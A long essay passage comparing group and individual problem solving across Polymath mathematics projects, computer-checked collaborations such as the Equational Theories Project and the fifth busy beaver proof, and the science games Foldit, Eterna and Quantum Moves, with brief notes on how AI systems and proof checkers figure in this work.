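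This is the best evidence for Tao's view, because a year of public discussion did not produce an idea that one person later found in about a month. But the month understates the effort, since Gilmer had already spent most of a year on the problem. He knew information theory during that earlier work too, and he thought that his years in machine learning had changed how he approached the problem. The group also helped a little, since ideas from the discussion on Gowers's blog encouraged him to continue.

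### Other reasons for the stalls

Individuals had also failed at these problems for decades. The discrepancy problem lasted about 80 years, the sunflower bound went 59 years without a comparable improvement, and the union-closed conjecture went 43 years without a constant bound. If a breakthrough was equally likely in every year, and each of the three projects equalled one year of work by everyone else, the chance of a breakthrough in at least one of them would have been only about 5 per cent.

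This calculation is crude because breakthroughs become more likely as better tools appear, but three failures are roughly what we should expect even if a Polymath project is much better than a typical mathematician working alone. Comparing each group with the person who eventually succeeded is also unfair, because we chose that person in hindsight. Gilmer's adviser, Michael Saks, had struggled with the union-closed conjecture too. However, the failures are evidence against the hope that a crowd would be many times better than the rest of the field.

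Some projects stalled while participants still had ideas to pursue. Polymath12 worked on Rota's basis conjecture, which starts with n bases of an n-dimensional space, written as the rows of a square grid. (A basis is a set of n vectors from which you can build every vector in the space.) Gian-Carlo Rota conjectured that you can always reorder the vectors within each row so that every column is a basis too. Timothy Chow, who had proposed the project, wrote on the polymath blog that it had lost momentum, perhaps because its main participants were busy with other things. He did not believe they were stuck, and he listed several promising leads, including a computer calculation that needed checking.

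In 2018 Matija Bucić, Matthew Kwan, Alexey Pokrovskiy and Benny Sudakov proved that you can always get about half of the columns. Richard Montgomery and Lisa Sauermann's *Asymptotically-tight packing and covering with transversal bases in Rota's basis conjecture* (2025) proves that you can get nearly all of them when n is large. Polymath12 might have got further if people had kept working on it, but nobody knows whether they would have found either argument.

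Polymath4 is a clearer case of getting stuck. Its participants wanted a method guaranteed to find a prime of about size x in fewer than roughly √x steps. Tao reported on the polymath blog that one promising approach had components that were each fast enough on their own, but that the participants could not get the whole procedure down to √x steps, let alone below.

Leadership also matters. Tao said in *Crowd-Sourcing* (Ball, 2014) that without an active leader, the first burst of activity can fade quickly. By then, he and Gowers had started all but two of the projects. This dependence on two people limited how many projects could run, but it cannot explain why Polymath5 stalled, since both of them worked on it and it attracted more posts than Polymath1.

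Tao's explanation therefore fits Polymath4, Polymath5, Polymath10 and Polymath11 fairly well, while Polymath2, Polymath6 and Polymath12 mostly lacked time and people. His explanation is also a little too easy to apply in hindsight. We tend to conclude that known techniques were enough if a group solves a problem, and that the problem needed a new idea if the group fails. Maynard's change to the sieve, which Polymath8 had missed, looked like a modest variation on known work once he had found it.

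### A problem solved in five days

Polymath14 began unplanned in December 2017, when Apoorva Khare posed a problem and Tao put it on his blog. The people who joined the discussion solved it within five days.

The problem is about groups, which are collections whose elements can be multiplied and inverted. Khare wanted to know in which groups every element can be given a length that obeys three rules: only the identity has length zero, the length of xy is at most the length of x plus the length of y, and the product of n copies of x has n times the length of x. Ordinary distance from zero obeys these rules for the whole numbers, with addition in place of multiplication. It was not clear whether any group in which xy and yx can differ has such a length.

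Some participants tried to construct an example, while others tried to show that none exists by studying the commutator xyx<sup>−1</sup>y<sup>−1</sup>, which is the identity exactly when xy = yx. They found upper limits on its length and kept lowering them. Siddhartha Gadgil wrote a program that combined the rules in many ways, found a better limit and printed a proof of it. Pace Nielsen, who had also been a main contributor to Polymath8b, studied the printed proof and found a trick in it that worked much more generally. Other participants then lowered the limit to zero, which proved that xy = yx for all elements x and y of any group with such a length.

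The trick was new to the participants and came out of an exchange between several people and a program, so groups can sometimes find new ideas. But the problem was much easier than Frankl's or Erdős's, in that nobody had spent decades failing to solve it. It also resembled the search for smaller prime gaps, because everyone could see the current limit and try to lower it. The published paper had six authors, and one of them could plausibly have found the proof alone with a few more weeks.

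### Adding AI to Polymath

In *Group and semigroup puzzles and a possible Polymath project* (March 2026), Gowers proposed a new problem that ChatGPT had found for him. It concerns strings of the letters a, b, c and d and their inverses. You may swap adjacent c and d, and for every other pair of letters, x and y, you may replace xyx with yxy. Gowers wanted to know whether some procedure can always decide if these rules reduce a given string to nothing. He also used ChatGPT to program a game in which people try to reduce strings by hand.

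Gowers planned to start with an algorithm and have people look for a solvable puzzle that it couldn't solve. If they found one, they would improve the algorithm to cover it and start again. If they couldn't, they would try to prove that the algorithm always works. He already had an algorithm that solved every puzzle he gave it. Looking for a puzzle that it can't solve is close to a self-contained sub-task, and a program can check each attempt. The final proof would be much harder to divide up.

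Two weeks later, Kalai, Hajaj and Kaminer (2026) proposed in *Polymath Plus AI* to invite AI agents to comment on a Polymath project alongside people. Each agent would receive a short statement of the problem and a link to the discussion so far, then write three or four paragraphs, which might contain a new idea, proof, counterexample, program or response to someone else. Kalai and his co-authors planned to start with a couple of pilot projects. The agents would see the whole discussion, as Gowers's original participants did, so the pilots would test open collaboration rather than factored cognition.

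Neither proposal seems to have led to much so far. Gowers wrote three more blog posts by mid-August, all on other subjects. The only comment below Kalai's announcement on the polymath blog was an advertisement for unrelated work on the Riemann hypothesis.

AI systems have made progress on many open problems without a public discussion of this kind. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average computing time per result at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. They included a proof that five colours are not enough for the plane, which addresses the problem Polymath16's participants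 had been discussing since 2018.

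## Equational theories and the fifth busy beaver number: many small proofs checked by computer

When Gowers proposed the first Polymath project, Tao advised looking for problems that would "generate a number of simpler sub-problems" for people to work on in parallel. According to Quanta Magazine, he also knew that organising and checking the contributions might be the hardest part. Two later collaborations chose problems that split into millions of cases, and they had computers check the answers. In both, programs settled nearly every case. The few that remained took months or years and needed ideas from people who had studied them closely.

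### What a proof checker does

Lean and Coq (now called Rocq) are proof assistants, programs in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. The software translates a proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and previously accepted theorems. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, an anonymous volunteer or another program, so mathematicians can also trust very long Lean proofs that AI systems write.

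Strangers can therefore build on each other's theorems without reading the proofs. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) contrast their project with an ordinary mathematical collaboration, in which fewer than ten people, who may know each other, cross-check everything. The project had more than fifty contributors with very different backgrounds, who produced far too much to check by hand.

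The kernel does not check whether a theorem means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. When participants in the Equational Theories Project used another program, an automated prover, they misjudged which part of a formula "for all x" applied to, and the program produced valid proofs of the wrong statement. Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. For the busy beaver result, the statement and definitions take up 121 lines, and the proof takes up almost 38,000.

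### Twenty-two million questions about algebra

Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. It concerns operations that combine two elements to give a third, as addition does, but need not follow the usual rules of arithmetic. Such an operation, written ◇, can be described by a multiplication table. A law is an equation that must hold whichever elements replace the letters, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times. The participants wanted to know, for every ordered pair of these laws, whether a table that obeys the first must also obey the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

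Many of these are easy. The commutative law implies x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (y ◇ z) ◇ x, because y ◇ z is an element and can swap places with x. But x = x ◇ y does not imply x = y ◇ x. Suppose ◇ always gives the first of the two elements. Then 1 ◇ 2 = 1, as the first law requires, but the second law would make it 2.

About 8.2 million implications are true and 13.9 million are false. Simple substitutions like the one above proved about 15,000 of the true ones. Chaining these together gave about four million more, because A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C. Automated provers, which search for proofs on their own, supplied nearly all the rest. All the true implications can be derived from 10,657 direct proofs.

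To refute false implications, a computer tried every table with up to four elements. The search took 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of the tables together refuted 13.6 million implications. Provers and small tables can therefore settle about 99 per cent of the questions.

There are about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> tables with five elements, too many to try, so people had to choose which kinds of larger table to search. One productive kind uses the formula x ◇ y = ax + by and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. For example, the table for x ◇ y = x + 7y, with remainders after division by 11, obeys the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y), because the right-hand side works out as 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x. But x ◇ x is 8x, so the law does not imply x = x ◇ x. Once somebody had suggested a type of formula, a computer could run through millions of examples. By 16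 October 2024, only 362 implications were still open.

### The last two dozen

Bolan and colleagues estimate that perhaps two dozen of the false implications required delicate constructions of their own. Some of the methods for the harder cases produce infinite tables. For example, the law x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)) does not imply x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. To show this, you can start with four entries of a table:

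0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 0 ◇ 2 = 0, 1 ◇ 0 = 3.

These already break the second law, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) is 2 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 is 3. You then fill in the blanks one at a time, forever, putting a new number in each and adding any other entry the first law requires.

This works only if the first law never requires two different values in the same place. Suppose x ◇ y and z ◇ y both equaled w for different x and z. The law would then require y ◇ (y ◇ w) to be both x and z. You can prevent this with a rule that no value appears twice in the same column. The law doesn't require a second rule, that x ◇ y never equals y, but it helps avoid some awkward cases. The participants could use programs to find the rules that a law forces on a table. Some harder laws also needed well-chosen extra rules. The participants could not fully automate guessing these, although a prover could quickly show that a guess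 was bad. People often overlooked cases when they checked these constructions by hand, and Lean exposed gaps that sometimes forced them to change the rules.

Logicians had long filled in tables this way, but other constructions came out of the project. In one, the participants took a small table that obeyed both laws, replaced each element with several copies, and adjusted the entries. The adjustments that preserve a law are the solutions of a set of linear equations, so a computer can look for one that preserves the first law and breaks the second. Expanding a five-element table to 25 elements in this way disproved one implication that holds in the original table.

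The hardest case was showing that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). The participants combined many of their earlier constructions, first deciding how the squares, x ◇ x, should behave and then defining the rest of the operation. Finding the argument and writing it in Lean took several months, and several people wrote the finished proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long. The project completed its table of implications on 14 April 2025, so the last 362 answers took about six months, compared with a few weeks for the other 22 million.

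The participants also asked which implications hold for finite tables, and settled all but one and its mirror image. In December 2025 they still did not know whether every finite table that obeys x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) also obeys x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. They suspected that some finite table obeys the first equation but not the second, but nearly all their methods had failed to find one.

The Equational Theories Project comes closer to factored cognition than any of the Polymath projects. According to Bolan and colleagues, a participant could work on a few implications with a single technique, without having to understand anyone else's contribution. However, nobody had to work out how to split the problem, because it was a list of separate questions from the start. The organisers still needed a reasonable grasp of the whole to create tasks, review definitions and help people who were stuck.

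The group was certainly faster than any member would have been, and it pooled expertise in algebra, Lean and automated provers. Probably nobody has read all the proofs, so in a literal sense no member held the whole completed table in mind at once. But nobody has to weigh the answers against each other to reach a verdict, as they would with the parts of an economic plan. One person could also have done much of the work alone, because Prover9, an old and virtually discontinued prover, turned out to be able to prove every true implication by itself. Somebody understood each of the hard refutations well enough to explain it to others, and nothing suggests that a strong algebraist with enough time could not have found them.

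### Turning the table into advice

Answering every question in a set may not help anyone predict the answer to a new one. Bolan and colleagues suspected that they had missed some more interesting, human-readable proofs by using provers so early. They had developed an elaborate theory of one law before finite tables made it unnecessary, and would never have done so if they had found the tables first.

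The table does contain strong patterns. The participants trained a small neural network on a random 0.5 per cent of the answers, and it predicted nearly all the rest with 98.9 per cent accuracy. But its predictions come without reasons, and the network takes up about 700 kilobytes even when compressed, whereas the table of answers compresses to 40.

In March 2026, Tao's blog post *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* announced a competition to condense the results into a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes. Tao, a board member of the SAIR Foundation, launched it through the foundation with the mathematician Damek Davis. The cheat sheets had to be readable by people, but the organisers scored them by how much they helped cheap AI models decide whether one law implies another. Tao hoped the winning sheets would capture the most productive techniques, or even advice that applies to other mathematics.

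According to the blog post *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, the public problems were mostly split evenly between true and false, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Tao reported that the cheap models did no better on their own and reached about 55 to 60 per cent with a suitable prompt. *Less Is More* describes trying more than 40 prompts over five weeks. On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 59.75 per cent without a cheat sheet, and its accuracy levelled off between 60 and 79 per cent with one.

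The first stage produced several cheat sheets that gave reasonably accurate predictions, so some of what the project learned fits on a few pages. Accurate predictions are weak evidence of understanding, because a cheat sheet can help a model guess correctly without helping it find a reason, and a weak model may fail to use good advice. The second stage is a better test because, under the rules in SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, every answer must come with a Lean proof or a finite table that refutes the implication. A finite table cannot refute the roughly 820 implications that fail only for infinite tables, so this test leaves out some of the project's most inventive constructions.

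### The fifth busy beaver number

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its rules specify what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol it reads. If no rule covers the current combination, the machine halts.

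In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long such a machine can run before it halts. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 takes before halting, if it starts on a tape full of 0s. Allen Brady had proved by 1983 that S(4) is 107, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Showing that this is the record requires proving that every other five-state machine either halts by then or never halts. Alan Turing had shown that no single program can decide whether a machine halts for all Turing machines. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

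There are about 16.7 trillion ways to write the rules for a five-state machine. Most differ only in the names of the states or in rules that the machine never uses. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that filling in each rule only when the machine first needs it leaves 181,385,789 machines.

In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge (bbchallenge), an online collaboration to settle them. Hundreds of people joined the discussions, most of them software engineers or students without a university post. They wrote programs called deciders, which analyse a machine and output "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Each decider specialises in one kind of endless behaviour, according to *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025).

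The most useful kind of decider looks for loops. If a machine returns to the same state, tape and position, it will repeat itself forever. The same is true if it keeps repeating a pattern while moving along the tape. Most of the other deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting situation, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. If such a set exists, the machine can never halt. The set may include many situations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe than the machine's history.

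| Method in the final proof | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Detecting loops and early halts | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets based on short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets based on repeated words | 6,577 |
| Closed sets that contributors supplied in advance | 40 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 |
| Matching it to another machine with a known answer | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

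### Thirteen stubborn machines

Only 13 machines, or about one in 14 million, required individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps and then settles into a pattern that repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki discovered this with a program that skips long stretches of the calculation. Another, Skelet #10, keeps two counts in Fibonacci numbers, one at each end of its tape. It would halt if the counts got out of sync, and two people independently worked out that they never do.

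Skelet #17 was the last machine to be solved. A contributor called savask worked out that it transforms a list of numbers in a complicated way and halts only if the list reaches a particular form. Chris Xu proved in a separate paper that this never happens, and mxdys wrote a different proof in Coq. Work on these machines passed from person to person more successfully than in Ought's relay. One person often gave the next a precise description of a machine's behaviour, and Coq could confirm the final argument. But each person who made progress had to understand the machine they were working on, and nobody split the work on a machine among people who didn't understand it.

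mxdys also joined everything into one proof. Until then, the group had accepted a decider only if its author gave a written argument that it was correct and somebody else reproduced its results with a separate program. Some members had begun to use proof assistants, but most believed that going through all the machines inside one would take too much computing. In the spring of 2024, mxdys released a Coq proof that did this. The first version left 82 machines open, and the second left only Skelet #17. The complete proof took about 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop, and later improvements reduced this to 45 minutes.

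The proof contains two years of the group's work, including Coq proofs by Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen for the other 12 stubborn machines. Because Coq checked these proofs, mxdys could include them without following every detail. But mxdys also improved existing deciders and wrote new ones, including the loop detector that accounts for 97 per cent of the machines. mxdys, who did most to complete the proof, therefore understood much of it, and succeeded with an approach that most of the others had thought impractical.

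This problem also allows an unusually good comparison with one person's work. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian programmer who goes by Skelet, published a program that he said left only 43 five-state machines undecided. All 13 of the difficult machines were either on his list or among those he said he could settle by hand, and the group's second most productive decider was based on one of his methods. A single contributor had therefore come close to the answer almost 20 years before the collaboration began. However, his program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code, so other people had little way of knowing whether it was right.

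The group solved the machines that Georgiev could not, and it turned many claims that were hard to trust into a proof that anyone can check. It pooled many people's knowledge, and perhaps no member knew every part of the proof. Nothing in the history suggests that any of the ideas was beyond a capable person with unlimited time. For oversight, the gain in trust may be the more important result, but it depended on a question that could be stated exactly in Coq.

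### Why six states are so much harder

With six states there are about 33 billion machines. By September 2025 the group had settled all but about 1,214 of them, using deciders and some 2,000 individual proofs. The deciders failed on about one in ten million machines, much the same share as with five states. But some of the unsettled machines appear to be far harder than Skelet #17.

The group calls one of them Antihydra. It starts with the number 8. If a number is even, Antihydra multiplies it by 3/2. If the number is odd, Antihydra multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and the even ones already have such a large lead that, if the sequence behaves like a series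 of coin tosses, the chance of Antihydra ever halting is less than one in 10<sup>200,000,000</sup>.

That evidence is overwhelming, but it isn't a proof. The question resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture, which also concerns a simple rule that treats odd and even numbers differently. Blanchard and colleagues list about a dozen other six-state machines that seem to pose problems of similar difficulty. They consider it lucky that no five-state machine does. They also predict, partly as a joke in the tradition of Brady's prediction, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

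Deciding whether a single machine in such a list halts can amount to solving a famous problem. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so splitting S(744) into one question per machine would make the Riemann hypothesis one of the sub-tasks.

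More contributors could still help with many of the remaining six-state machines, since each is a separate problem and a new decider may settle several at once. Computing more of Antihydra's sequence is also a self-contained sub-task, and a program can check the result, but if the machine never halts, no amount of computing will prove it. A proof would have to show why the odd numbers can never get far enough ahead to make it halt, and none of the deciders has done that.

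## Foldit, Eterna and Quantum Moves: puzzles with an automatic score

In the online games Foldit, Eterna and Quantum Moves, a computer scores every attempt at a scientific puzzle, finished or not. Lean and Coq, by contrast, can confirm that a finished proof is correct but can't measure how close an unfinished one is. The games' scores let players see at once whether a change has helped, even if they have no training in the science. In Foldit, players can also continue from where another player stopped.

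### Folding proteins for points

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a particular shape. The natural shape almost always has a lower energy than any other, so in principle a computer can find it by searching for the lowest energy. But even a small protein has about 1,000 ways to bend and turn, and a search easily gets stuck in a wrong shape where every small change raises the energy.

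David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed a program called Rosetta to do this search, and volunteers ran it on their home computers. A screensaver showed them the protein folding. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better, which led to Foldit.

Foldit players can pull and twist a three-dimensional model of the protein by hand. They can also attach virtual rubber bands to it or run automatic tools, such as "wiggle", which moves the whole chain towards lower energy. The game highlights atoms that are too close together, empty spaces, and water-repelling parts that should be buried inside. The score is the energy that Rosetta calculates, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Players compete on a leaderboard, but teammates can continue from each other's models.

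In 2010 the game's developers reported a comparison between players and one of Rosetta's best automatic methods on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. Both started from the same rough models. The players did better on five proteins and about equally well on three. On the other two, Rosetta's models were closer but still basically wrong.

In one of the puzzles the players won, two neighbouring strands of the protein were in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to pull much of the structure apart, which made the score far worse, and then put it back together. Rosetta tried some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high. About 8 per cent of the players made the swap. The top scorer did it within two hours of play, producing a model about 1.4 ångströms from the true structure (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). None of Rosetta's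 models came within 2 ångströms. This is good evidence that people could beat the program, but the winning idea came from individuals who could see the whole protein and had a plan for it.

### Three players and a monkey virus

Foldit's best-known success came the following year. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) describes an enzyme from a virus that causes AIDS in monkeys. The enzyme has only 114 amino acids and researchers had good crystals of it, but they had failed to work out its structure for more than a decade.

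X-rays passing through a crystal produce a pattern of spots, whose brightness gives only part of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule. Researchers often fill in the rest with an approximate model. For this enzyme, models based on related proteins and models from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), another laboratory technique, were not accurate enough. A newer automatic method also failed, although it had worked in over half of the cases with similarly good starting models.

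Foldit players received ten of the NMR models and had three weeks to improve them. On a team called the Contenders, a player named spvincent combined pieces of existing models and brought the protein's strands much closer to their true positions. A teammate, grabhorn, started from that model and improved the core. A third, mimi, then tucked in a loop that had been sticking out. When the competition ended, the researchers tested the top-scoring models against the X-ray data and found that mimi's was good enough to solve the structure, which they finished a few days later.

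The score made this work much easier to hand over than the code in Ought's relay, as with the wheel that Derex's students passed along. mimi could fix the loop without knowing why spvincent had arranged the strands that way. But all three could see the entire protein, and nobody knows whether spvincent could have finished alone with more time. Players produced over a million models of the enzyme, so this was also the most successful of many attempts.

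Foldit players did less well in CASP9, the 2010 round of a contest in predicting protein structures. They did worse than the best programs when the structures of related proteins were known. When none were known, the players started from models that Rosetta had already optimised. Almost any change lowered the score, so most players made tiny adjustments to models that were wrong. For one protein, though, Rosetta produced a nearly correct model but ranked it only fourth out of five. A team called the Void Crushers recognised it and improved it into the best entry from any group.

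For the contest's last puzzle, the researchers scrambled the doubtful parts of the starting model, which gave players room to improve the score. The Void Crushers then produced the best-ranked model for the hardest target in its category. For the monkey virus, the researchers therefore chose starting models with poor scores. Like the designers of Ought's experiments, they had to work out what kind of task the contributors could do well.

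### Players against crystallographers

A later contest compared players with individual experts. Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues (2016), in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, gave the same experimental data on a yeast protein to 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 students and two automatic programs. Each participant or program had to fit the protein's chain of amino acids into a map of where its electrons were.

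A Foldit team's model was the best, but only after the researchers had removed parts of it. Foldit required players to model the whole protein, including regions where the map was too blurred to be useful. The researchers kept only the regions that the best crystallographer had chosen to model. The players' model then fitted the data marginally better than the crystallographer's and had fewer atoms too close together. Horowitz and colleagues thought that part of the advantage came from Foldit's energy calculation, which takes more into account than the crystallographers' software does.

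One player made most of the moves in the winning model, and teammates refined it. Kestemont, a team member, writes in *Story Line of The Foldit protein structure discovery* that they did most of the early work by hand and gradually let scripts take over. The result is impressive for amateurs, but a team drawn from 469 people only narrowly beat the better of two experts, each working alone. This falls well short of the best-member baseline.

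### Recipes that players rewrote

Foldit players could also save a series of moves as a "recipe", which others could run, copy and change. Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, studied three and a half months of recipe use in 2010, during which 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes almost 159,000 times.

The most popular recipe was Blue Fuse, which a player called vertex adapted from one by Steven Pletsch. Rosetta's energy calculation normally gives a heavy penalty when atoms get too close. Blue Fuse reduces this penalty so the protein can squeeze together, then restores it so the atoms push apart again and may settle into a better arrangement. It repeats this cycle several times and keeps the best result.

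Baker's laboratory had meanwhile developed Fast Relax, a still unpublished algorithm that worked in almost the same way. Scientists had been weakening the penalty since the 1980s, but weakening and restoring it repeatedly was new. The researchers tested the algorithms on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse reached lower energies than Rosetta's older method, Classic Relax, in much less time. Fast Relax was better still. But when the researchers rewrote Fast Relax using only the simpler tools available to players, Blue Fuse did better in runs of less than 200 seconds, and players usually ran Blue Fuse for about two minutes.

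Recipes are a good example of people building on each other's ideas, because a player could run someone else's recipe, check the score and change a few lines. However, Blue Fuse fits on a single screen, so vertex could easily understand all of it. A small group of scientists also had the same idea independently. Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that could produce a top model by itself, and players still had to decide which recipe to use and when.

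### Designing new proteins

In protein design, the designer invents a shape and looks for a chain of amino acids that will fold into it, which reverses the usual puzzle of finding the shape of a given chain. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences, according to *Protein engineering*, a 2026 review.

In the project described in *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), players started with a straight chain and could change both its shape and its amino acids. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that the players produced more than ten million models. The researchers made 146 of the top designs in the laboratory, and 56 of them (38 per cent) folded properly. The researchers also worked out detailed structures for four designs, which closely matched the players' models.

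The score was not reliable at first. The researchers used early designs to find weaknesses in the software, and improved it until non-experts could use it to design working proteins. A similar problem had arisen when they first added electron maps to Foldit. Players ignored the maps because their usual strategies still earned the most points, so the researchers included the fit to the map in the score. A score lets people contribute without understanding the science, but someone who does understand it has to make sure that the score rewards the right thing.

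### Eterna's laboratory

In Eterna, players design RNA, a molecule made from four units labelled A, C, G and U. A pairs with U, and G pairs with C, so a chain can fold back on itself. For example, GGGAAAACCC can form a hairpin in which the three Gs pair with the three Cs and the As form a loop. Players receive a target shape and a chain made entirely of As (Rowles, 2013, *Power to the people*), and change letters until the chain should fold into the target. This becomes hard when the shape has many paired sections, because part of one may pair with part of another.

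Eterna estimates how a chain will fold, but the estimate can be wrong. Researchers at Stanford University therefore also make players' designs and expose them to a chemical whose reaction with each letter helps to show how the chain has folded. Players see the results and can use them in the next round. Lee (2014) reports that 37,000 people had joined by then, and that players learned from dozens of these rounds how to solve problems on which automatic methods failed.

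Players wrote down rules for good designs, including some previously unrecognised ones for preventing a chain from folding wrongly. One such rule might be to avoid repeating a short run of letters, since the copies could swap partners. The researchers then used machine learning to combine the best rules into a program called EteRNABot. In a year of tests on a dozen design problems, both the players and EteRNABot clearly outperformed earlier programs. Carnegie Mellon University (2014), whose researchers worked on the project with Stanford, noted that EteRNABot was faster than the players but its designs were not as good.

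This is similar to distillation, and it also seems to pool knowledge, because the program combined rules from different people. But the tests compared the whole community with other programs, so they do not show that the community did better than its own best player.

Some players went on to study what makes a shape hard to design. Stanford Medicine's *journal to publish paper by video gamers* (2016) announced a paper whose lead authors were players who had discovered that more symmetrical shapes are harder. *DesiRNA*, which describes a recent design program, explains that symmetry and repetition make letters more likely to pair with the wrong partners. Eterna's scores gave these players a great deal of evidence, but they had to notice the pattern themselves.

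### How Quantum Moves lost its victory

Some designs for quantum computers hold atoms in laser beams called optical tweezers. These computers have to move an atom quickly without disturbing it. In Quantum Moves, the atom appears as liquid in a well. The player uses the mouse to move a second well to the liquid, pick it up and carry it back to a target without making it slosh. The score, called fidelity, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the atom's final state matches the intended one. The player aims to score at least 0.999 in as little time as possible.

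In a 2016 *Nature* paper, a team led by Jacob Sherson at Aarhus University reported that players had beaten the best algorithm the team tested. The team also used the players' solutions as starting points for an algorithm, which improved them further. Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* quoted an outside physicist calling the result "really mind-blowing". The comparison seemed to favor the computer, which had run from about 2,400 starting points for six hours each, or 600 days in total.

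The physicist Dries Sels soon found that a very simple method did better (*Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, 2017). He divided the journey into 40 steps and allowed the tweezer 128 positions at each step. His program started with random positions. It picked a step, tried all 128 positions while leaving the other steps unchanged, and kept the best. It did this for every step, then repeated the whole pass until nothing improved. One pass took a few seconds on a laptop, and a large share of the runs finished in about four passes.

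Sels also estimated the shortest possible journey with ordinary mechanics. To carry an atom of mass m over a distance L in time T, starting and ending at rest, a simple smooth path needs a peak acceleration of 6L/T<sup>2</sup>. A tweezer of strength A and width σ can pull with a force of at most A/(σ√e), where e is about 2.718. The atom therefore escapes unless

T ≥ √(6mLσ√e / A).

With the game's settings, this gives a minimum time between 0.092 and 0.102 in the game's units, which agrees with the numerical results. The formula doesn't contain Planck's constant, which would normally appear in one for a quantum effect. Moving the atom is therefore much like carrying a glass of water without spilling it, which explains why people with no knowledge of quantum physics did so well.

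It was still unclear why the original algorithm had done so badly. Grønlund (2019), in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, confirmed Sels's result and found that two other standard methods also beat every player. One was a basic version of the method on which Sherson's team had based its own algorithm. The team disputed the findings but provided its code almost half a year after Grønlund had asked for it.

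Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, found a reversed plus or minus sign in the program. The error made the program weaken the tweezer when it should have strengthened it, until the tweezer could no longer carry the atom. Most of those 600 days of computing had gone into switching off the tweezer. With the sign corrected, the same program beat all the players' solutions. Grønlund also showed that the team had used a different algorithm to improve the players' solutions, and that the players had found only one of the two strategies credited to them.

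*Nature* retracted the paper in July 2020 at the team's request. In ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team wrote that it had compared the players with "a severely handicapped algorithm". It acknowledged that small tests could have revealed the mistake before publication and that it should have taken its disagreement with other researchers more seriously.

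The paper's mistake was in the baseline, not the players' scores. To claim that a crowd can do something a computer cannot, researchers need to try as hard to make the computer succeed as they did with the crowd. The 2010 Foldit comparison is less open to this problem because the laboratory that built Rosetta knew it well, but it still tested only one automatic method. The monkey-virus result is stronger because many people had spent years trying to solve that structure with different methods.

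In *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) tried again with new code, a new version of the game and three different problems. Players could now run an algorithm on their own devices to improve their solutions, and their results were about as good as those of the best standard methods on a computer cluster. Using the cluster to improve the players' solutions was the only approach that came close to the best result on all three problems. So the players may have supplied useful starting points, but the main comparison was with random ones, and experts would normally choose better starting points than that.

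### Where players stand beside AI

AI has largely taken over Foldit's original task of predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a huge advance in this at the 2020 CASP contest, and researchers also use AI to design new proteins. Even before that, players did better when they had experimental data. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that, for one protein in the 2018 contest, players could not get near the correct shape from computer models alone but reached it once they had a map from an electron microscope.

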